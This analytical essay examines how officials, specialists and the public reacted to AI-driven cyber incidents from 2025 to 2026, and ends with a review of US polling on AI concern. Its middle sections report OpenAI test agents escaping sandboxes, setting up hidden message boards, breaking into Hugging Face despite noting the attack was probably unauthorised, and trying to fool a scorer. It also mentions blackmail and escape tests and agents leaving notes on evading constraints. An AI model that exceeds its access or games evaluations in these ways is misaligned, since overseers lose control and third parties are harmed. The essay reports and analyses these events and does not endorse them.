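The essayist suspects that the July 2026 incidents drew more reaction partly because the companies involved, which had authority on the subject, stressed that the incidents mattered. GTG-1002 is the only earlier case that companies emphasized in this way, so it is the best available test of the idea.

| Case | Who published it | Harm outside the laboratory | Attacker | Official response within about five weeks |
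|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic, in its own announcement | A few successful break-ins | Chinese state-sponsored group | Two letters and a hearing in Congress |
| Mexican breach | Gambit Security | Hundreds of millions of stolen records | Unidentified | Little or none |
| Mythos Preview escape | Anthropic, in a system card | None | None | A meeting with banks and a letter, both about software flaws |
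| JadePuffer | Sysdig | One unnamed victim | Unidentified, seeking money | Technical alerts |

How an incident was presented seems to have affected how much attention it got. Anthropic's announcement of GTG-1002 led to front-page coverage and a hearing, while a small firm's report of a much larger theft led to neither. But the announcement did not produce lasting action, and interest had faded within two months. A prominent source can apparently get an incident onto the agenda, but something else has to keep it there. Even the first half of that conclusion is tentative, because only one of the four cases was well presented.

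The claim that Anthropic buried the Mythos escape is less convincing. The account is on page 55 of a 244-page document, but it is the first incident in the opening summary of the chapter on the model's behaviour. Reporters easily found the blackmail test, which also came from a system card of more than a hundred pages. The tone may have mattered more than the page number, because a reader could reasonably come away reassured. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one whose behaviour best matched its developers' intentions. It said the model was probably also the riskiest in this respect, because a more capable model does more damage when it goes wrong. It then described the risks from earlier versions as "ultimately manageable".

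The essay acknowledges in a footnote that the Hugging Face break-in was more serious than Anthropic's similar incidents because OpenAI's model had found and used a previously unknown software flaw. The greater severity could explain some of the July reaction that the essay attributes to the companies' messages.

If presentation does matter, the growing number of attacks is a problem, because each case is likely to get less attention when a company reports dozens in one document, even from readers who are not tired of the subject. Anthropic gave GTG-1002 its own announcement in November 2025. The company's misuse report of September 2026 covered 37 groups, according to the listing in Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), an entry in a research library on malicious software. Anthropic had also published collective reports before GTG-1002,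 so the format was not new.

### Could people have grown used to them?

GTG-1002 had hardly any precedent, so few people could have grown used to such attacks. Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had reported on what it called "vibe hacking", in which criminals used Claude but still directed the work themselves, so security specialists could have seen GTG-1002 as the next step. Most legislators and newspaper readers were probably hearing about a largely automated attack for the first time. Their interest faded anyway, as it does with most news stories.

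The next similar event, the Mexican breach, drew a weaker reaction from Congress even though far more people had their data stolen. But the cases differ in ways that matter to American politicians. The victims were foreign, no rival state was involved, and a little-known company published the findings. Washington's indifference is also not evidence of how Mexicans reacted.

Mythos provides a better test of habituation. If officials had become used to warnings about AI and hacking by April 2026, they should have reacted slowly to another one, but Bessent and Powell met the banks on the day of the announcement. Dishabituation, in which a stronger stimulus revives a fading reaction, could explain their quick response. But it should also have drawn more attention to Gambit's full report on Mexico, which came out three days after Mythos, and policymakers still paid that report little attention.

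People also cannot get used to incidents they have never heard of. The press covered all four, but a story in Live Science or CyberScoop reaches a small part of the public, and few readers would recognise the name GTG-1002.

Security professionals are the group most likely to have become habituated, because they probably heard of every case. Expel's headline, with its quotation marks around "first", sounds weary, as if written by people who had read many such announcements. But the company gave specific reasons for its calm, including the operator's mistakes and the continued effectiveness of ordinary precautions. Its judgement was about one attack, and would have been just as reasonable if JadePuffer had been the first AI-run attack its staff had read about.

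### Little visible harm, and hackers to blame

None of the four incidents closed petrol stations or cut off water supplies. A person whose tax record was stolen in Mexico might suffer fraud years later without learning why. The victims of GTG-1002 and JadePuffer remained anonymous, so reporters could not interview them. Low visible harm helps explain why the public stayed calm, but it explains less about how officials reacted. They responded fastest to Mythos, before anyone had used it in an attack, and did least about the Mexican breach, the most harmful of the four. The Hugging Face break-in caused no shortages or deaths either.

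The officials' behaviour is better explained by whom they blamed. In its letter to Amodei, the House committee said GTG-1002 showed what a hostile state could do with American AI even when the company had strong safeguards and reacted quickly, and it credited Anthropic with a central role in stopping the attack. At the hearing, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, Thanedar (2025), the senior Democrat on one of the subcommittees, began with two decades of attacks by hostile nations and named China as the most active threat. To people who saw GTG-1002 as Chinese espionage with a new tool, the natural response was better defence.

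Anthropic encouraged this reading. In its announcement, it argued that developers should keep building models that criminals can misuse in this way because the same abilities are crucial for defending against such attacks. Mythos did help organisations find flaws in their own software, which gives the argument some support. The argument also made each new attack a reason to give AI to more defenders. Expel similarly said of JadePuffer that the person behind the agent is accountable.

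This cannot explain the muted response to the blackmail test or the Mythos escape, which involved no attacker. People could attribute that behaviour to the test itself, because Anthropic had set up the blackmail scenario and the simulated user had asked for the escape. Neither explanation fit the Hugging Face break-in, because no hostile state or criminal had directed OpenAI's models and nobody had asked them to attack another company.

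## Why did the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 cause alarm?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of the hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July. When it told the public the next day, politicians and prosecutors reacted more strongly than they had to any earlier AI-run attack, and other companies began searching their records for similar cases.

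### How the models got out

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that stop its public products from hacking and was running the models as agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

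The trouble began in training two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in a shared store of software packages, asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the store became an unplanned message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the store, and on 4 July their heavy use took the store offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

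The next day agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again. On 10 July one of them found 14 working logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. By 11 July agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers, and over that weekend they took more credentials, some private data and copies of internal code. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One of them paused, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part.

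OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the events of 7 to 13 July. They counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board, and found that 700 agents had joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts said the agents were trying to steal the test answers, but METR and Redwood found that they already had a way to produce them. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

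### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system" and said that this matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting. The company did not know whose system it was, but supposed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the breach as one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. At that point readers could reasonably assume that a criminal was behind the attack, as with JadePuffer.

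On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible and called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reports that the disclosure drew global attention. A Fortune (2026) headline on 22 July called the event a warning shot. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that on 23 July two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that named the break-in as an example. The sponsors had probably been working on the bill before OpenAI's disclosure, which came only two days earlier.

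The damage to Hugging Face did not change between 20 and 22 July, but in that time people learned that no human had directed the attack, and that the company responsible was famous, American and had not noticed the attack for a week. These facts emerged together, so their timing does not show which of them caused the alarm. Some of the growth in coverage would have come anyway as reporters learned more.

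Another escape suggests that the break-in caused alarm partly because it had a victim. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) noted that on 20 July OpenAI had described pausing an unreleased model after it got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub, the code-sharing site. That case also involved OpenAI and no human attacker, but the officials who wrote to the company two weeks later did not mention it.

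### The other companies' cases

On 23 July Anthropic began checking 141,006 earlier runs of its own hacking tests. It stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes models entering the systems of three real organisations, with the earliest case in April. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a firm that runs such tests for AI companies, had left the connection open.

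In one case, a model uploaded malware to a public code library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had written that doing this on the real internet would not be acceptable, but then concluded from weak evidence that it was still in a simulation. In another case, an older model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. The newest of the three models stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

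Anthropic argued that its cases were closer to an operational failure than to misaligned behaviour, because its models had used an open connection and basic techniques, while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. This fairly describes the difference in severity, but neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to contact had noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic had missed it too until OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.

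More cases followed. Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test run by Irregular, and many outlets reported it the next day. Irregular said it was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed and involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) kept a running list on his blog, which includes a British government case, in which testers had deliberately given agents internet access, and one at Google, which did not disclose its incidents between July and September, when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them.

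| Developer or tester | What the models did outside the test | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face and used accounts on four other services | 8–13 July | 16 July (by Hugging Face), 21 July (by OpenAI) |
| Anthropic | Entered the systems of three organisations | April–July | 30 July |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tried to slip malicious code into a real software project, without success | 25–28 July | 4 August |
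| Meta | Entered one company's systems | Not disclosed | 5 August |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems | May | 18 September |

Several of these events took place before the Hugging Face break-in, so the cluster of news in late July and August came more from increased searching and disclosure than from a sudden increase in escapes. The news still changed how people could interpret OpenAI's case, because within about two weeks one company's blunder had become an industry-wide problem.

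### From the first letters to the second pause

On 3 August, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, announced a letter dated 31 July in which they requested a briefing from OpenAI. They asked how the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and why the company had apparently failed to detect them in real time (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

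Fifteen state attorneys general wrote a much harsher letter the same day. They told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records, protect staff who reported wrongdoing, and stop testing its models' advanced hacking until it could show it could do so responsibly (letter text, Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Brenna Bird of Iowa, who led the group, said the AI had "weaponized itself, which is extremely scary" (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026).

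All fifteen attorneys general were Republicans, and the break-in gave some of them a new complaint against a company they were already pursuing. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* mentions a letter that Republican attorneys general sent in May about OpenAI's nonprofit status, and Florida had sued the company over ChatGPT in June.

Members of Congress sent more letters as new cases came out. Two days after Meta's disclosure, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent its chief executive a long list of questions (Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester, 2026). On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar and dozens of colleagues asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. In a separate letter, members asked the Speaker of the House to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). Alabama's attorney general announced a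 subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). On 2 September, Casar called OpenAI's reply insufficient because the company had not released its logs (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

Not everyone was alarmed. Platformer's column *A big week for AI denialism*, published the week after OpenAI's disclosure, complained that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied. One technology writer on Willison's list asked whether the affair was a very bad marketing stunt.

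On 18 August, OpenAI itself announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, as Axios reported in "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules..." (August 2026). Eight days later, OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and described the break-in as a warning shot "for us and for the world". It gave the abilities of its next model, Astra, as a separate reason for tightening its safeguards, so alarm over the break-in does not fully explain the delay. Anthropic also halted some training for a time, according to a machine-written summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

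In September it emerged that OpenAI's agents had also used public wikis to exchange messages, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said that they had known about this for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so.

The same month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. "AISN #81" (September 2026), from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, described a surge in public attention to AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. Between 12 and 14 September, the OECD's monitor also logged statements by company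 leaders about slowing AI development.

Coxon's resignation was a warning from an insider and involved no new harm, so it is hard to say how much of September's alarm came from the incidents. The break-in had made such a warning easier to believe, but even in a quieter year people might have listened to a researcher who gave up a job at a leading company.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It described the pause in "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026).

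### Had staff come to treat the warning signs as normal?

The attorneys general wrote that "red flags" had preceded the break-in, all of them drawn from the Reuters report. According to Reuters, which relied on unnamed people, an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from OpenAI's constraints. Monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many tests running at once. Reuters could not establish whether the notes or the disconnected monitors had anything to do with the break-in. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were.

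A month later OpenAI confirmed in a technical report that there had been warnings. In late May a team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a hacking test and the message board. OpenAI reported that the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the software store, and the hacking tests resumed two days later.

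The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" for a pattern she found in the history of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. NASA and its contractor had seen damage to the booster rocket seals on earlier flights, and each safe landing made the damage look more acceptable. Seven months before the break-in, Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, recommended an essay that applied the idea to AI.

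The idea applies to OpenAI only if staff noticed something wrong, saw no harm follow and came to accept it. The advice of 27 June is the closest match, because people who knew that agents were communicating without permission and probing the network let them continue. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test had broken into Hugging Face.

Other facts fit habituation less well. On 5 July OpenAI took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the software's maker, which was not a casual response. OpenAI says that the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or grasp why it mattered, although other staff had seen it in May and June. That looks more like people failing to pass on what they knew than a shared belief that the board was fine. The break-in also came only about six weeks after the first sighting, whereas NASA had years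 to get used to damaged seals. Staff could not have grown used to much of the activity because they never saw it, as OpenAI was not running its tools for checking models' written reasoning on these tests.

Staff may have grown used to models cheating. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend, as a long-standing problem in all leading models, and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has seen. Engineers who deal with cheating models every week could easily have seen the message board as another case of the same problem. But OpenAI has not published the reasons for the advice of 27 June, so this is a guess.

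On 26 August, OpenAI responded to the charge of missed warnings in a technical report and a blog post. It wrote in the report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the blog post that they "should have". It has since written rules on who must escalate a concern and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It was still reviewing how staff had handled the earlier signs. METR and Redwood could not settle the matter either, because OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, a limit that also troubled Casar.

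The idea fits parts of the wider industry better. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it an "open secret" that AI developers had long expected an incident of this kind. Running tests without close monitoring, despite expecting an accident, is much closer to what Vaughan described. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that he did not understand why leading laboratories failed to review their agents' logs, a step he considered basic. Google explained its silence by saying that its model had done no harm and had stopped once it recognised a real company's systems. An organisation that judges near misses only by their harmless outcomes will learn little from them.

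The wiki case suggests the opposite, that at least some of OpenAI's staff were still worried. Employees who thought the activity was normal would have had little reason to tell reporters about it, and executives would have had little reason to press them to keep quiet.

Staff may have come to accept such incidents by June, but the company was quicker to act by September. In May, nobody halted the runs over internet access that OpenAI had not intended, and on 27 June staff decided against stopping. In September, the company stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days because a research model had limited internet access. The later model may have been more dangerous, but the change looks like sensitisation.

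### Did the break-in revive a dulled reaction, or had earlier incidents prepared people?

The break-in may have caused alarm because it was new and more serious than the AI-assisted hacking that officials and the public had grown used to hearing about (dishabituation). Alternatively, earlier incidents may have taught people what such an event would mean, so they understood this one quickly (accumulation). If accumulation explains the alarm, we would expect officials to have cited the earlier cases in their letters, bills and speeches, and to have drawn on proposals those cases inspired.

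Officials responding to the break-in mostly did not cite earlier AI incidents. Ogles had co-chaired the December hearing on GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude, but he and Ramirez mentioned no AI attack from before July in their letter. The attorneys general did not mention one either, and their "red flags" all came from inside OpenAI. Blunt Rochester called the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta cases the first publicly confirmed instances of advanced models launching unauthorised attacks on their own. She named no earlier incident, but wrote that Congress, the intelligence community and experts had repeatedly warned of such behaviour.

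A citation would have been good evidence of preparation, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it. A lawyer who wants OpenAI to preserve records has no reason to mention a foreign intelligence operation that used a competitor's product. Ogles may have understood the break-in better because of the December hearing without saying so. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that the officials who signed the letters could have foreseen the danger from public reports, and calls their surprise the most surprising part of the affair.

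A bigger problem for the dishabituation explanation is that officials' reactions had not clearly dulled beforehand. The House committee wrote to Anthropic 13 days after the disclosure of GTG-1002 and to OpenAI 10 days after the disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in. In April the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had met bankers about Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. The reaction in August was much broader, involving fifteen states and dozens of members of Congress, but hardly faster.

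Dishabituation should also have revived interest in the older incidents, and there are faint signs that it did. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, the AI Incident Database added an entry on the web posts Mythos had made during its escape test in the spring, though the editors' usual backlog could explain the timing. But the August letters did not mention the theft of hundreds of millions of Mexican records, by far the largest harm in the earlier series.

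The simplest explanation for most officials' alarm is that this was a new kind of event. Cyberattacks by humans had called for better defences, but this time a company had lost control of its own models, which called for someone to supervise the company. Every letter included questions about that supervision.

Specialists were better prepared. Hugging Face recognised the break-in as a scenario that had been forecast before it knew who was responsible, and journalists were using the phrase "warning shot" within a day. AI researchers also knew which questions to ask. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works for a competitor, asked whether the main agent had known about the hacking or whether its subordinate agents had drifted from its goals, according to Fortune (2026). Years of writing about such risks had prepared these people at least as much as the previous nine months of incidents.

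Concern grew from one case to the next during the summer. Ogles and Ramirez wrote about one company's models. A week later Blunt Rochester cited three companies and asked Meta about "precursor incidents". In a letter from Casar's office on 10 August, he and his colleagues asked about the British tests and a further case at Irregular as well as Hugging Face. Each disclosure made it harder for a company to present its own case as a freak accident, and gave officials another reason to ask what else had happened.

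The people who followed the story most closely were meanwhile becoming harder to startle. On 28 July, Willison wrote about Hugging Face's technical account as a lesson for the entire software industry. He greeted Anthropic's cases two days later with "It happened again!", and Meta's with "Stop me if you've heard this one before". By mid-September he was joking that Google had finally caught up on "Felony Bench", an imaginary benchmark for breaking into companies. The later cases were also less serious than OpenAI's, which would justify some of the change in tone. He kept recording them, and in August he created a tag for the subject, which held 20 posts by 10 October.

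## Did public concern fall, hold or rise as incidents multiplied?

The programmers who followed the 2026 break-ins most closely were harder to startle by September, but they are a small group. Opinion polls measure baseline concern among everyone else. On most of the questions that American pollsters repeated, concern held steady or rose from 2024 to 2026 as incidents multiplied. It should have fallen if people were getting used to AI incidents and forgetting each one. Concern did fall for two years in one poll series before recovering, and one age group has grown calmer since 2023.

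### Comparing each question only with itself

In early March 2026, YouGov (2026), an online polling company, found that 47% of Americans expected AI to have negative effects on society and 16% expected positive ones. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) found 46% negative and 31% positive. Most of the rise in positive answers probably came from a change in the answer options. The first poll offered "equally positive and negative", which 27% chose, while the second offered "neither positive nor negative", which 17% chose.

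Questions about the worst outcomes are even harder to compare. At the start of June, YouGov (2026) reported that most Americans did not see AI as an existential threat. In September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These polls don't show whether the Hugging Face break-in, which happened between them, raised concern. People can be concerned about something they think unlikely, and Quinnipiac reported no earlier figure for its own question.

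Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. This agreement doesn't show whether views were becoming more or less negative. Roser left out polls of people who sign up for online panels, because such samples can be badly biased. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while a survey that recruited people at random found 3%. Volunteer panels can still be useful for measuring change if their bias stays about the same from one survey to the next.

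### Seven repeated questions

McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the Pew Research Center's yearly figures, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports those it collects with Bentley University. Both surveys use randomly recruited panels, as does the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) phones random numbers. YouGov (2025) relies on volunteers, and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* also uses a non-random online sample. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports the newest series, which Ipsos runs online. All seven surveys cover only the United States.

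| Pollster | What the figure measures | Sample and dates | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, in McClain and Park | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 3,488, 22–28 June 2026 | 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 3,270, 4–11 May 2026 | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | 1,099, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 34% (December 2024), 40% (March 2025), 41% (April), 47% (June), 45% (August), 49% (January 2026), 46% (April) |
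| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 1,397, 19–23 March 2026 | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| Rutgers | Angry about AI | 5,154, 5 July–1 August 2026 | 19% (late 2024), 30% (summer 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 1,320, 16 June–19 July 2026 | 42% (February–March 2026), 40% (June–July 2026) |
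| Reuters and Ipsos | AI is having a negative impact on society | 1,277, 17–20 September 2026 | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |

### While incidents rose in 2024 and 2025

Pollsters disagree about this period. Pew found no change, Gallup found less worry and YouGov found more.

From 2023 to 2025, the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI stayed within a point of 51%, while the AI Incident Database's yearly count more than doubled. The only large jump in Pew's figures came earlier, from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular. The 2021 figure was 37%, though Pew worded the question slightly differently that year.

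Concern can stay level even as people habituate, as long as new incidents add as much concern as forgetting removes. If incidents were the only source of concern and people forgot at a constant rate, the average incident in 2025 must have added only about 40% as much concern as one in 2023, because there were about 2.4 times as many. But Pew would also have found level concern if incidents had hardly affected people's answers, or if most people never heard of the extra ones.

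Gallup's figures look the most like habituation, but it seems more likely that many people had come to think better of AI. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, as incidents multiplied, but trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose over the same two years. Being tired of bad news would not have given people a reason to trust companies more.

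YouGov's surveys, by contrast, found rising concern. In December 2024, Americans were about as likely to expect AI to have positive effects on society (35%) as negative ones (34%). By March 2025, YouGov (2025) found 40% expecting negative effects, and by the end of June the figure was 47%. Each survey had about 1,100 respondents and a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin on a change between two surveys is about 5.5 points, well below the 13-point rise. Concern that AI could end the human race also rose, from 37% in March to 43% in June.

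Seven points of the 13-point rise came before May 2025, when Anthropic published its blackmail test, so the test, though widely reported, cannot explain the whole rise. In YouGov's series, baseline concern seems to have built up over several months. Gallup's yearly figures could fit with this if attitudes softened until late 2024 and then hardened, but a yearly survey cannot date such a change.

### The first half of 2026

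YouGov (2025) put public concern at 45% in August 2025, in a survey of 1,122 people. YouGov (2026) recorded its highest figure, 49%, among 1,133 people on 8–10 January 2026, during the scandal over Grok's sexual deepfakes. By April the figure was 46%. These differences are all within the margin of error. The share expecting "very negative" effects moved more, rising from 20% in August to 27% in January before falling to 24%. The scandal may have caused a brief rise above a steady baseline, but three readings are too few to be sure.

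Americans' support for regulating AI kept growing after their concern about it had levelled off. Between March 2025 and April 2026, the share who told YouGov that they felt "concerned" about advances in AI was unchanged at 47%, and the share who felt "skeptical" fell from 44% to 38%. Over the same period, the share who wanted AI to be "much more regulated" rose from 41% to 48%. It had been 34% in December 2024.

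In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share expecting more good than harm fell by only 4 points, from 38% to 34%, while the share with no opinion fell by 7, from 18% to 11%. The rise seems to have come more from undecided people forming a negative view than from optimists changing their minds. If people were becoming habituated, we would expect more of them to be indifferent.

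Gallup's figure returned to 39% in May, almost as high as in 2023. The rise came a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which is consistent with dishabituation, but worry had also risen between Quinnipiac's two surveys, both done before the announcement. Gallup also found the biggest change among young adults, who were becoming much more pessimistic about jobs.

### After the Hugging Face break-in

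Pew's latest survey ended two weeks before the break-in, and Annenberg's ended two days before OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible. Rutgers questioned people both before and after that date but reports a single figure for the whole period. Comparing the two sets of answers, as Frey and Kirk did with mass shootings, would separate the effect of the news from the longer trend.

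Quinnipiac and Ipsos repeated their questions in September, after other companies had disclosed similar cases and a researcher had left Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. Neither found a surge in concern. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected more harm than good, two points lower than in March. Ipsos' figure rose from 36% in August to 39%, the highest since its series began in March. Each survey had a margin of error of 3 points, so this rise could be chance.

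One reason may be that both questions are about AI's general effects. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, which an attack on a hosting company most of them had never heard of hardly affects. Even in September, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A question about severe risks might have shown a larger change. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a survey from 18–21 September, suggests this in its title.

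Neither series shows whether concern lasted, because their September readings came soon after the slowdown calls. In another Ipsos poll, which ran from 9 to 13 October and which Roser includes, 17% of Americans called AI an "extremely bad" thing for society and 2% called it "extremely good". But Ipsos asked that question for ABC News and *The Washington Post* using a different answer scale, so the results cannot extend the Reuters series into the autumn.

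### Fear for jobs

Besides incidents, expected job losses gave Americans a reason to worry about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% to 71%. Gallup found a rise from 73% to 79% in a single year, and Quinnipiac found one from 56% to 70%. YouGov found no change, with 64% expecting fewer jobs in both September 2025 and April 2026.

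Pew found that concern among adults under 30 rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026, while concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 56% to 47%. These changes largely cancelled out, which partly explains why the national figure looked so steady.

| Age group | Change in share expecting fewer jobs, 2024–2026 | Change in share more concerned than excited, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | +12 points | +16 points |
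| 30–49 | +8 points | +4 points |
| 65 and over | +5 points | 0 |
| 50–64 | +3 points | −9 points |

The more a group's fear of job losses grew, the more its overall concern grew. Four groups would line up in this order by chance about one time in 24, so the pattern is only suggestive. Causation could also run the other way, since people who had come to dislike AI may have expected more job losses from it.

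Pew's clearest decline was among people aged 50 to 64, whose concern fell every year, from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. This fits habituation, but it is hard to see why people in their fifties would get used to AI incidents when people in their twenties did not. Annenberg's age groups moved in the opposite directions from Pew's between spring and summer 2026, but those changes were small and each group had only about 200 to 500 people.

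YouGov's polling is evidence against job fears as the main reason more Americans came to expect AI to harm society. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, while the share of Americans who expected harm to society rose sharply. The share expecting job cuts then rose to 41% by April 2026, while views of AI's effect on society stayed about the same. The share of workers worried about losing their own jobs or hours stayed between 34% and 36% from July 2023 to April 2026.

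### Data centres and electricity bills

AI companies' data centres use large amounts of electricity, and many Americans object to having one nearby. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern, 24% said blackouts and 21% said job losses. Some negative answers in polls about AI may therefore reflect worry about electricity bills.

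Between Annenberg's February–March and June–July 2026 surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 40%, a change that could easily be chance. Both should have risen if anger about data centres had been driving the general view of AI. Young adults were the most opposed to data centres in the summer (70%), but their expectations of AI had not worsened since the spring.

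### Wider use of AI

Many more people used AI in 2026 than in 2024, and users think better of it than other people do. In March 2025, 28% of Americans used AI tools at least weekly, according to YouGov, and only 17% of them expected negative effects on society, compared with 50% of everyone else. By April 2026, 37% were using AI weekly. If each group's views had stayed the same, the growth in users would have lowered the share of Americans expecting negative effects from about 41% to about 38%. That share rose to 46% instead, so the spread of AI use probably masked part of the growth in concern.

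Users also became less positive. By June 2025, 27% of weekly users expected negative effects, although some of that change must reflect newcomers who were less keen than the first users. Familiarity with AI does not seem to have calmed people much. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults, even as the share who had used a major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72%.

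Annenberg found the opposite trend over a shorter period. The share of people who said they had used AI almost every day in the past month fell from 22% in spring 2026 to 16% that summer. Views of AI did not become more negative during this drop either.

### Party politics

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. If incidents alone had caused the rise, concern should have grown among conservatives too, unless they heard much less about the incidents.

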